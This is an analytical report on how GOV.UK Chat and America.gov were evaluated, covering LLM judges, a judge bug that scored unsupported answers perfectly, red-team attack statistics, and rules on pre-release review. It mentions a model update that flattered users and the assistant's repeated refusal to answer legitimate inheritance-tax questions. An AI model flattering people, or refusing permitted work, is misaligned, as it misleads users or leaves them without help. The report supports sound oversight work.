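GDS did not publish a pass mark for any stage. It rejected the 2023 version as too inaccurate and accepted the 2025 version at 90 percent, but an outsider can't tell whether 85 percent would also have been enough.

The assistant is still in development, and in August 2026 Government Digital Service's *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026) called it experimental. New users see three introductory screens, one of which warns that AI can make mistakes and encourages them to check the sources.

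### Which test informed which decision?

GDS assessed each version against six criteria:

- **Groundedness:** the answer strictly follows the GOV.UK guidance that the system retrieved.
- **Relevance and answer rate:** the assistant addresses the question and handles out-of-scope questions correctly.
- **Factual accuracy:** GOV.UK sources confirm every fact.
- **Factual completeness:** the answer includes all the necessary details.
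- **Reliability:** performance and answers are consistent.
- **Reputational safety:** the system limits the risk of inappropriate or inaccurate content.

Every change had to improve at least one criterion without making another worse. None of the six criteria measured how much harm a wrong answer would do, so a missing detail about a library card could count as much as a missing income limit.

The evaluation had three parts. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) explained the purpose of the first two in an official record of the system published in October 2025. Developers used automated tests to compare versions and components. They wrote test questions with ideal answers, and LLM judges scored the assistant's replies for qualities such as factual precision and recall. Other tests checked whether the system correctly sorted questions into types, such as greetings and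 requests for advice.

In the second part, content designers and subject experts scored conversations by hand. According to the record, the resulting figures were performance estimates for internal communication and "stakeholder alignment". This suggests that the officials who decided on release relied heavily on human scores, although GDS hasn't described that decision in detail. The manual work also included red teaming with the government's AI Security Institute.

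The third part, automated monitoring of live conversations, flags possible problems for people to review. It could inform a decision to restrict or withdraw the assistant after launch. The monitoring code is in a private repository, *govuk-chat-monitoring*, and GDS has not reported how many conversations the software flags or how many faults it misses. A random audit of unflagged answers, like the audit of passes described earlier, would help estimate the number of missed faults.

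Some decisions, including one about speed, needed evidence from more than one part of the testing. The assistant took an average of 10.7 seconds to answer, and users were more satisfied when GDS simulated faster replies. GDS considered showing each answer as the model wrote it, but launched the slower version. The change would have required redesigning the safeguards, which check completed answers for problems before users see them.

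### A perfect score without any evidence

The assistant's public code includes an example of how an automated test can miss unsupported claims. *Add faithfulness metric* by chaecramb (2025), a developer on the project, proposes a test of whether answers agree with the retrieved guidance. A judge model lists the facts in the guidance and the claims in the answer, then marks each claim "yes" if the facts support it, "no" if they contradict it and "idk" if it can't tell. The score is the share of claims not marked "no", so an answer with six supported claims and four that appear nowhere in the guidance would get a perfect score.

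The developer demonstrated the test on a question about passport applications. Because of a bug, the judge received no guidance. It marked every claim it assessed "idk". The answer got a perfect score, and the judge's explanation was that it "fully aligns with the retrieval context".

A colleague who reviewed the code asked whether an empty list of facts was a concern. The developer replied that the scoring followed DeepEval, an existing evaluation tool, and changed the code to stop early in such cases, but it still gave them a perfect score. The team added the test to the main code on 8 January 2026, and another engineer who ran it the same day traced the missing guidance to a faulty database query.

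The bug affected a command that developers run by hand, and nothing links it to the published accuracy figure. But it shows why a team should test its judge on answers known to be bad. Testing a single invented claim about passport fees would have revealed the problem, because the claim would have received full marks.

Even without the bug, this test cannot detect omissions, because an answer that leaves out an income limit contradicts nothing. GDS's measure of factual recall can detect them by comparing a reply with an ideal answer, but someone has to write that answer first. A new question from the public doesn't have one yet, so a person or another kind of test has to detect what is missing.

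The judge in this test was an OpenAI model and the assistant ran on Anthropic's Claude, so the team avoided the problem, discussed earlier, of a model grading its own answers. The documentation for *govuk-chat-evaluation*, the team's testing tool, also mentions judges based on Amazon's Nova models.

### How much did people read?

Staff scored about 4.5 percent of the questions and answers in the web pilot, and GDS reviewed answers to half of all the questions in the app pilot. GDS has not published the cost, but it was probably modest. At the earlier illustrative rate of ten minutes per answer and $50 an hour, reading both samples once would take about 400 hours and cost about $20,000.

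The app figure of 1,338 answers may include automated review. GDS lists those answers under "answer quality analysis" and doesn't specify who or what reviewed them, whereas it lists the 1,084 pairs from the web pilot under "manual evaluation".

GDS also studied how people used the assistant. In the web pilot, 99 people each attempted five timed tasks and 15 kept diaries for a week, but GDS hasn't reported how many participants reached the right conclusion. According to DSIT's record, using the assistant was faster and easier than browsing GOV.UK and comparable to using the site's search.

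Satisfaction was a poor guide to accuracy. In the app pilot, 73 percent of survey respondents found the assistant useful and 64 percent were satisfied. In 2023, the figures were nearly 70 percent and just under 65 percent for a version that GDS considered too inaccurate to release. The app pilot survey seems to have had only 45 responses, which gives a margin of error of about 14 points on satisfaction, so it could have missed a moderate change.

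### What does 90 percent accuracy mean?

GDS reports that accuracy rose from 76 percent in its earliest benchmark to 90 percent across all topics, which it credits to its data scientists and better underlying models. An answer counts as accurate only if it meets all the standards of published GOV.UK content, so the remaining 10 percent are not all false statements. Many of the failures answered only part of the question.

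The assistant also answered only 88 percent of in-scope questions. If the 90 percent accuracy figure covers only the questions it answered, about 79 percent (0.88 × 0.90) of in-scope questions received an accurate answer. An applicant who gets no answer can still call a helpline, so a refusal usually does less harm than a wrong answer. But an official who saw only the accuracy figure would overestimate how many people the assistant helps.

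If the 90 percent comes from 1,338 randomly chosen answers, its margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.90 × 0.10 / 1,338) ≈ 0.016

or about 1.6 percentage points. That is precise enough to show a real improvement on 76 percent, provided that the questions and the scoring were similar both times. It is much less informative about single topics. The app sorts its content into 11 subject areas, which would give each about 122 answers if questions were evenly spread. The last column of the table applies the earlier calculation for a clean audit.

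| Answers reviewed | Margin of error at 90% accuracy | Highest plausible rate of serious errors if reviewers found none |
|---|---|---|
| 1,338 (all topics) | 1.6 points | 0.2% |
| 122 (one of 11 equal topics) | 5.3 points | 2.4% |
| 30 (one scheme, for example) | 11 points | 9.5% |

If one answer in 1,000 contained a serious error, a sample of 1,338 would have a 26 percent chance of including none, while 15,000 answers would include about 15. GDS hasn't reported how many serious errors its reviewers found.

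The pilot users were also probably more comfortable with technology than the average benefits applicant, because they joined through Apple's system for testing unfinished iPhone apps.

### The 508 blocked attacks

Users made 508 attempts to defeat the safeguards during the two pilots, and GDS reports that the system blocked them all. If these were a random sample of possible attacks, the true success rate could still be as high as 0.6 percent. Automated sessions in the red-teaming study by Mulla and colleagues averaged 473 attempts. At a 0.6 percent success rate, an attacker who made that many attempts would have a 94 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

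The 508 would also leave out any attack that nobody recognised. DSIT acknowledges in its record that no one can guarantee every attempt will fail. The result is good evidence that the safeguards stop the kinds of attack pilot users tried, but much weaker evidence that they would stop a determined attacker.

### What GDS has not published

GDS says its accuracy scores come from both subject experts and automated tools, but not how much each contributed. It also hasn't published how often the automated judges agree with the experts, or how often the experts agree with each other.

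These omissions could matter more than the sampling error. Suppose an LLM judge alone produced the 90 percent figure. If it had the same error rates as the Mayo Clinic's judge, the correction described earlier would put the true figure at about 95 percent. If it passed half of the bad answers and failed 2 percent of the good ones, the true figure would be about 83 percent. If experts scored every answer, neither correction would apply.

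The test questions and ideal answers are also unpublished. Keeping some of them private is reasonable, as it is for the questions in the classified US tests. The Open Data Institute (ODI), by contrast, is releasing both the data and the code for CitizenQuery-UK, its test of how well language models answer questions from UK citizens. Outsiders could put some of those questions to GOV.UK Chat, but they would have to enter them by hand because the public can reach it only through the app.

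In March 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that GDS assessed the assistant through user testing and "independent evaluation", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The minister did not name the evaluator, but mentioned red teaming and safeguards developed with Anthropic, which supplies the model, and the AI Security Institute, another government body.

### What outsiders found

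Tax specialists at the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group soon found errors when they put common tax questions to the assistant in May. According to the group's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026), it correctly explained whether someone with £5,000 of bank interest needed to file a tax return, but it also told a user that giving a house to a sister would not create a capital gains tax bill, when it could.

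A third answer was harder to classify. A user with a pension of £33,000 asked whether they would have to repay a winter heating payment, and the assistant began with a confident "No". Repayment depends on total income, so other income could have taken the user over the £35,000 limit. The assistant mentioned the limit further down, where a hurried reader might miss it. The group concluded that accuracy on tax questions was below 90 percent, but cautioned that its sample was much smaller than the government's.

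The consumer organisation Which? also found omissions. An answer about rental income left out the restrictions on deducting mortgage interest. The assistant also repeatedly refused to explain how to reduce inheritance tax, apparently because it treated the question as a request for advice. Which? notes that users remain responsible for their tax even if the assistant misleads them. Under the heading "Human review", DSIT's record describes users checking the linked pages themselves, which leaves the final check on each answer to them.

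In the best-known dispute, which concerned childcare, tax expert Dan Neidle told The Times that the assistant gave misleading answers, as Horton (2026) reported in *GOV.UK gets conversational as government launches AI chatbot*. A user earning £99,000 asked how a £1,000 rise would affect their tax-free childcare. The assistant reportedly replied that they would remain eligible because no upper income limit affected them at that level. Eligibility ends when adjusted net income goes over £100,000, so the user could have remained eligible, but a few pounds of savings interest could have put them over the limit.

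The department disputed the criticism and called the assistant's responses appropriate, according to National Technology News' *UK government launches Claude-powered AI chatbot*. Under GDS's own standard, an answer that omits a decisive threshold should probably fail. If the pilot's reviewers were as lenient as the department, a stricter panel would have reported less than 90 percent.

### Is it more accurate than a human adviser?

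Ian Murray, then the minister for digital government, told The Times that the assistant was "much more accurate than the human context". Bearing & Course Advisory objects in *The model is not the service* (2026) that a human adviser works within a wider service. An adviser can ask for missing details, check the person's records, or pass a difficult case to a specialist. GOV.UK Chat can ask clarifying questions, but it has no access to personal records, and GDS was still working on transfers to human staff.

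The objection is persuasive, but a fair comparison should also count the people who give up while waiting for an adviser. Some government call centres receive about 100,000 calls a day, according to the UK government's *Millions to get faster, easier access to government support*. An imperfect answer at midnight may also be better than none. The government is keeping its helplines open, so the assistant's effect will depend partly on whether people with complicated cases still call.

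GDS has not published the evidence needed to support Murray's claim. It reports that the assistant scores higher than popular consumer chatbots on government questions, but gives no accuracy figure for human advisers. GDS could put the same questions to helplines and to the assistant, then have experts score written versions of the answers without knowing their source. If advisers were right 85 percent of the time and the assistant 90 percent, about 680 answers from each would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. GDS reviewed more answers than that in each pilot. The experts should also record whether each caller got the right outcome, to address the objection.

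### America.gov

The US government does not appear to have published any account of how it tested America.gov before launching it on 29 September 2026. It may have tested the assistant thoroughly in private, but outsiders have no accuracy figure, sample size or list of criteria. Oberoi reports that the service draws on more than 29,000 official sources and that Google is a technology partner. Most of the public evidence about its answers comes from people who tried it after launch, such as a physician who asked 37 health questions and found both right and wrong answers.

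Some of its answers changed within a day. At launch, the assistant told users that official assessments had not found enough fraud to change the result of the 2020 presidential election, contradicting President Trump. When asked the same question on 30 September, it said it did not provide political commentary or analysis of past elections, according to The Straits Times' *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026). It continued to contradict Trump's claims about inflation. It was unclear whether officials had changed the settings, and the White House said only that it would keep updating the service to provide accurate information.

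An evaluator could score the new reply as a correct refusal or a failure to answer, depending on whether the assistant's scope includes the history of federal elections. The agency that runs the assistant usually defines that scope, so it can raise the assistant's score by declaring difficult subjects out of scope. Publishing the scope before launch would make such changes visible.

A sudden change also makes earlier test results less reliable. An agency can detect many changes automatically by asking a fixed set of questions every day, and a person can then review any answer whose meaning has changed. GOV.UK Chat needs the same check because GDS designed it so that new models can replace old ones.

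Both governments plan to go beyond answering questions. America.gov is due to support forms, applications and renewals from 2027, and GDS is experimenting with software that can complete tasks for users. The 90 percent figure for GOV.UK Chat covers written answers only, so it can't show how often such a system would fill in a form incorrectly or send it to the wrong office.

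## When should a high-stakes public institution use both?

A public institution should usually use both human review and automated evaluation when its system will produce many outputs and a rare mistake could seriously harm someone. This choice is largely left to the institution, because American, European and Canadian rules all require some preparation before release but none requires anyone to read a sample of the system's outputs.

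### What the rules require before release

*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21), a 2025 memorandum from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), sets minimum practices for US federal agencies that use "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. OMB presumes that this includes AI used to decide on critical federal benefits or to diagnose and treat patients. A system can count as high-impact even if a person makes the final decision.

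Before release, the agency must test the system and write an impact assessment. OMB leaves the method of testing open. An agency that cannot inspect the model may question it and observe the answers, or send test data to the vendor and receive the results. If the vendor sends back results without the model's outputs, the agency has to trust the vendor's grading. A colleague who did not help develop the system must check the impact assessment for gaps, and the official who accepts the risk must sign it. OMB mentions "human review" only in its rules on appeals and on monitoring systems already in use.

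Agencies had until April 2026 to document these practices, and they must stop using any high-impact system that doesn't comply. Small, short pilots are exempt if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them. The officer can also waive a requirement that would increase risk overall or unacceptably impede critical operations, but the agency must publish a summary of each waiver.

The memorandum does not bind state governments, which process food-stamp applications. It may not cover an information service such as America.gov either, since the people who act on its answers are mostly members of the public, not officials.

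The EU's AI Act is more specific about testing. *Article 9*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, requires the provider of a high-risk system to test it before release against metrics and probability thresholds chosen in advance. One threshold might be that the system wrongly refuses at most 0.5 percent of valid claims. Either people or software may do the grading. A ministry counts as a provider if it develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it into service under its own name.

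Providers assess their own compliance, without an outside body, for most of the sensitive uses listed in the Act, according to the European Commission's *Article 43*. Biometric systems are the main exception. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex VI*, the provider checks its quality management, its technical documentation, and whether the design process matches that documentation. The provider must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification.

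These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in July the European Union postponed them because technical standards, guidance and national authorities were not ready. According to the law firm White & Case's summary, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as access to essential public services, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Older systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply. A ministry that releases a benefits tool in November 2027 could therefore run it for almost three years without meeting the requirements, if it does not significantly change the design.

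Canada comes closest to compulsory human review. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* applies to automated systems that make or support administrative decisions about individual clients. It requires a department to complete an impact assessment questionnaire and publish the results before the system goes into production. The score places the system on a level from 1 (little impact) to 4 (very high impact).

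From level 2 upwards, the department must also commission a peer review and publish it, or a plain-language summary, before the system goes into production. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* calls for at least one expert at levels 2 and 3 and at least two independent reports at level 4. Reviewers should normally have five years of relevant experience, and the guide suggests allowing one to three months for the review. But reviewers assess the project's documents "without necessarily replicating the outputs", so a system could pass without any reviewer reading one of its decisions.

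| Rules | Testing before release | People must read outputs | Who checks the work | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Required, by any method | No | A colleague outside the project | Signed impact assessment |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Required, against preset thresholds | No | Usually the provider itself | Technical documentation |
| Canada's directive, levels 2 to 4 | Reviewers look for evidence of it | No | One or more experts | Published impact assessment and peer review |

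### When does added review pay for itself?

An institution that has to make its own choice can start with the money. Adding human review to an evaluation pays when

outputs in service × share seriously wrong × share of those errors that review would prevent × loss per error > cost of the review

In an invented example, a service will give a million answers, of which 0.5 percent would be seriously wrong, and human review would prevent a tenth of those errors, or 500. Reviewers read 1,500 answers twice, at ten minutes per reading, which takes 500 hours and costs £30,000 at £60 an hour. The review breaks even if the average serious error causes a loss of £60.

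The result depends heavily on volume. For an agency that gives only 20,000 answers, the same review would prevent ten errors, at a cost of £3,000 per error. The volume should include only answers given before the next major change, because a new version needs its own review. If the million-answer service replaces its model every three months, each review covers 250,000 answers and breaks even at £240 per error.

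The loss per error is an average that includes wrong answers that users ignore or correct in time. If one in ten users who receive a wrong answer acts on it, an average loss of £60 means a loss of £600 for each person who acts. That is roughly three months of the maximum food-stamp payment for one person, and someone who wrongly believes they are ineligible could easily lose more.

The hardest number to estimate is the share of errors that review would prevent. Reviewers find examples of a fault and developers then remove its cause, so the benefit depends on how many future errors would have had the same cause.

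In the example, 1,500 answers contain 7.5 serious errors on average. If each reader misses 56 percent of them, as in the teaching-video experiment, and the two readers miss errors independently, together they notice about five. The chance that they notice at least one error from a given cause is 1 − e^(−m), where *m* is the average number of errors they notice from that cause. With 50 equally common causes, *m* is about 0.10 and the chance is about 10 percent. The table assumes that developers completely fix every cause the reviewers find.

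| Equally common causes of serious error | Share of errors prevented | Break-even loss per error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | £6 |
| 10 | 40% | £15 |
| 50 | 10% | £61 |
| 100 | 5% | £120 |

Human review is therefore good value against a few common faults, such as an outdated page that the assistant keeps citing, but poor value against a long list of unrelated ones.

An automated judge can improve these odds by selecting which answers people read. Suppose a judge with the same error rates as the Mayo Clinic judge first grades about 25,800 test answers, slightly more than the number of questions in GOV.UK Chat's web pilot. It would flag about 1,500, of which about 116 would be seriously wrong, compared with seven or eight in a random 1,500. Even if there were 100 separate causes of error, reviewers who read the flagged answers could prevent about 55 percent of the errors, and the break-even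 loss would fall from £120 to about £11. The grading would cost about $1,300 at the price in the Wisconsin study, plus the cost of setting up and validating the judge.

This is the main financial argument for using both methods, although the real gain would be smaller because the calculation assumes that the judge detects every kind of fault equally well. That is unlikely, so reviewers should spend some of their hours on answers that the judge passed.

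For the same £30,000, reviewers could read 3,000 random answers once instead of reading a smaller sample twice, and they would notice 6.6 serious errors on average rather than 5.1. Double reading makes more sense when the agency also needs a reference standard to validate its automated judge.

### What the sum leaves out

The calculation treats one person losing £30,000 and 500 people losing £60 as equally bad. A late payment can make up for a delayed benefit, but it may not get back the home of someone who was evicted in the meantime. An institution can list the harms that money cannot repair and pay people to look for them regardless of the calculation's result.

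It also ignores whom the errors affect. Suppose that 5 percent of users write in a minority language and get seriously wrong answers 5 percent of the time, while everyone else gets them about 0.26 percent of the time. The overall rate is still 0.5 percent. A random sample of 1,500 answers would include only about 75 to the minority group, with about four serious errors, and reviewers who noticed two of those might not see a pattern. A £60 loss also hurts a poor household more than a rich one, so averaging losses in pounds understates the harm to people with little money.

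Rights of appeal reduce the harm from some errors. OMB requires agencies to offer people affected by AI-enabled decisions a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate. But someone who never applies because a chatbot wrongly told them they were ineligible has no decision to appeal. An agency that counts appeals as a safeguard should subtract from its estimate of harm only the losses that appeals recover.

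Public bodies often have to give reasons for their decisions, and an error rate does not show whether those reasons are sound. A system can reach the right outcome with an invented justification, and a test that compares only outcomes would pass it. *Hybrid AI for Explainable and Accurate Conversational Agents in eGovernment* argues that a caseworker cannot reasonably be accountable for a chatbot's answer without valid legal reasoning. The researchers therefore limit the language model to the conversation and use a separate program to apply the law.

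Their example is a Danish grant for students with disabilities. If the agency asks an applicant for more medical information, it must set a deadline. If the applicant neither replies nor asks for an extension, the agency decides on the information it has, which often means a rejection. The program stores these steps as explicit rules and tracks which steps have happened. This design also makes it easier to divide evaluation between software, which can test the rules exhaustively, and people, who can check whether the rules match the law and whether the language model understood what the applicant wrote.

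### Matching the method to the use

Automated checks alone are enough when software can verify the result, mistakes are easy to undo, and little is at stake. Even then, a person should test the checks on known bad outputs first. Kim accepts that a single comparison with human ratings may be adequate for low-stakes benchmarking, but not for clinical monitoring or regulatory assessment, where undetected errors have serious consequences.

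Human review alone suits small volumes, where setting up an LLM judge takes more work than reading everything. It also suits tasks for which nobody can write a workable rubric. If a ministry tested a tool that drafts condolence letters to the families of dead soldiers, experienced staff would probably recognise a bad letter without being able to specify in advance what makes it bad, so an LLM judge would have no stable standard to apply.

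Using both makes sense when an institution has many outputs to check and errors are rare but serious. *Failure-Centered Runtime Evaluation for Deployed Trilingual Public-Space Agents* (Meng, 2026) describes one way to divide the work. A technology company tested a digital receptionist in the lobby of an international financial institution with 27 questions, each in Mandarin, Cantonese and English. An LLM judge scored each of the 81 answers out of 24, but was used only to select answers for people to review. An answer qualified for review if it scored below 20, if the judge rated its risk as anything other than "excellent", or if scores for the same question differed by three points or more between languages.

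The average score was high, at 23.15, but scores differed between languages for 14 of the 27 questions, by nine points in one case. The judge also gave some low-scoring answers its best risk rating, so an institution that used only that rating to choose answers for review would have missed them. The test was tiny, and Meng does not claim that the method has reduced harm, but the results do show that a hybrid evaluation should have several ways of sending an answer to a person.

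The next table applies the cost test to three uses, again with invented numbers. Reviewers read 1,500 outputs twice and prevent a tenth of the serious errors. Doctors cost £150 an hour and other reviewers £60.

| | Internal drafting aid | Benefits decision tool | Hospital summariser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs before the next version | 100,000 | 40,000 | 200,000 |
| Share seriously wrong | 2% | 1% | 0.2% |
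| Errors prevented | 200 | 40 | 40 |
| Cost of review | £30,000 | £30,000 | £75,000 |
| Break-even loss per error | £150 | £750 | £1,875 |

Human review is hardest to justify for the drafting aid, even though the aid has the most errors to prevent. A civil servant who gets a bad draft of a routine email loses a few minutes rewriting it, which costs far less than £150. Automated checks for invented links, leaked personal data and wrong formats should be enough. This changes if staff start using the tool to write refusal letters or stop reading its drafts before sending them. OMB counts a major change in a system's purpose as a "significant modification" that can make earlier tests misleading. After such a change, an agency should repeat the evaluation with people involved.

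A wrongly refused benefit can easily cost the claimant more than £750, so the benefits tool needs both automated evaluation and human review. Code can recalculate every award, because the rules give one correct amount. An LLM judge can compare each written reason with the policy manual. Caseworkers should then read the refusals the judge flagged, plus a random sample of the decisions it passed, without seeing its verdicts. They might sample refusals more heavily than approvals, since the claimant bears the cost of a wrong refusal and may not be able to afford to wait for an appeal.

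The financial case for using both is closer for the hospital summariser. Doctors will notice most serious errors before they cause harm, but the few that do cause harm can cost far more than £1,875, and some of that harm is irreversible. Doctors are also a weaker safeguard than the hospital may assume, because they use the summary to avoid reading the full notes. Omissions are a particular risk. Before seeing any summaries, physicians can list the facts that each test patient's summary must contain, such as allergies and blood thinners, and an automated judge can check every summary against the list. Physicians can then read the summaries that fail and a sample of those that pass. If 0.2 percent of summaries contain a serious error, a random sample of 300 would include fewer than one on average, so reading at random is a poor way for physicians to find faults.

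The hospital's legal position is less clear than the benefits agency's. Under the American memorandum, a federal hospital's position depends on whether the summary is a principal basis for treatment or only one of several things a doctor consults. In Europe, it depends largely on whether the summariser counts as a medical device. The hospital has good reason to do the same testing either way.

### Can human review make a bad system look safe?

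Ben Green, who co-wrote the pretrial experiment mentioned earlier, doubts that requiring human involvement protects the public. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to do the oversight the policies expect of them. The policies then legitimise flawed systems, because agencies and vendors can point to the human overseer and avoid responsibility for any harm.

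Green was writing about people who supervise decisions once a system is running. Review before release avoids some of the difficulties, because no claimant is waiting for an answer and reviewers can discuss what they find. But the objection still applies if the agency has already announced a launch date and wants reviewers to sign off.

The usual reply is that review works if reviewers have enough time, relevant expertise and the power to block a release. Canada's guide gives reviewers time and expertise but does not let them block a release. The department can reject a recommendation if it explains why, and a senior official considers the report and the response before launch. OMB's internal reviewer can also only comment, and OMB does not specify how much time or expertise that person needs. The chief AI officer who sets up the independent review must also promote AI adoption across the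 agency, and these two duties can conflict.

Time is the easiest of the three to provide. The 500 hours in the cost example would take five people five weeks at 20 hours a week, and the release plan has to include those weeks.

Giving reviewers the power to stop a launch is harder to arrange. Reviewers in that example would notice about five serious errors on average, so a rule that any serious error stops the launch would stop almost every launch. A more workable rule would name a few grave errors in advance, such as telling someone with a medical emergency to wait. One confirmed case would then block the release until the developers fixed the cause and the reviewers tested again. A minister or agency head could overrule the reviewers, but only in writing and in public.

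An agency's past decisions are the best evidence of whether its reviewers have real power. The British government held back the 2023 version of GOV.UK Chat partly because of experts' scores, but OpenAI released an update that made its model flatter users even though its testers were uneasy about it. If an agency has reviewed 20 systems and never delayed one, either its developers are unusually good or its reviews make little difference.

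The reply answers only part of Green's argument. Reviewers who score outputs can estimate how often a tool wrongly refuses a claim, but they cannot settle by scoring whether an agency should use such a tool at all. Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm, show evidence that the planned human oversight works, and win public approval before adopting it. An agency can start providing evidence about oversight now by publishing the share of planted errors that its reviewers catch.

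### Would a shared testing service help small agencies?

The small agency in the cost example pays £3,000 for each error it prevents because a review costs the same however few people use the system. If 20 agencies of that size used the same assistant under the same rules, they could share one review, which would cost each of them £1,500 and break even at £150 per error.

In July, NIST (2026) announced a public testing platform called AI Technology Evaluation (AITE). Developers voluntarily submit models, and NIST runs them on hidden data that the developers cannot have trained on, then publishes the results. According to NIST's *FAQs*, organisations can also contribute data and have leading models measured on their own task without building test infrastructure. This could eventually help a benefits office that has a few hundred well-documented cases but no data scientists.

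The platform currently offers such an office very little. Its first three tasks concern quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures), genomics and events in videos, and NIST will accept very few outside tests in the first phase. NIST also warns against expecting similar performance on new data and tasks. A model's good AITE score would therefore be weak evidence that an assistant combining that model with an agency's own instructions and documents would perform well.

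A partnership between NIST and GSA, which operates America.gov, may be more useful. It aims to use GSA's USAi platform to give federal agencies clearer and more consistent ways to test AI before they use it. Agencies can also share assessments without a central service. OMB already tells U.S. agencies to reuse one another's assessments of AI performance, and a Canadian department can read the peer reviews that other departments publish.

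Agencies can share only some of the work because benefits rules differ between states. For Propel's test question about savings, the same reply can be right in one state and wrong in another. A central service could test security, refusals and reading level once for all agencies, but each agency would still need its own caseworkers to read answers about its rules, in the languages its applicants use. At the rates in the cost example, reading 200 such answers once would cost about £2,000.
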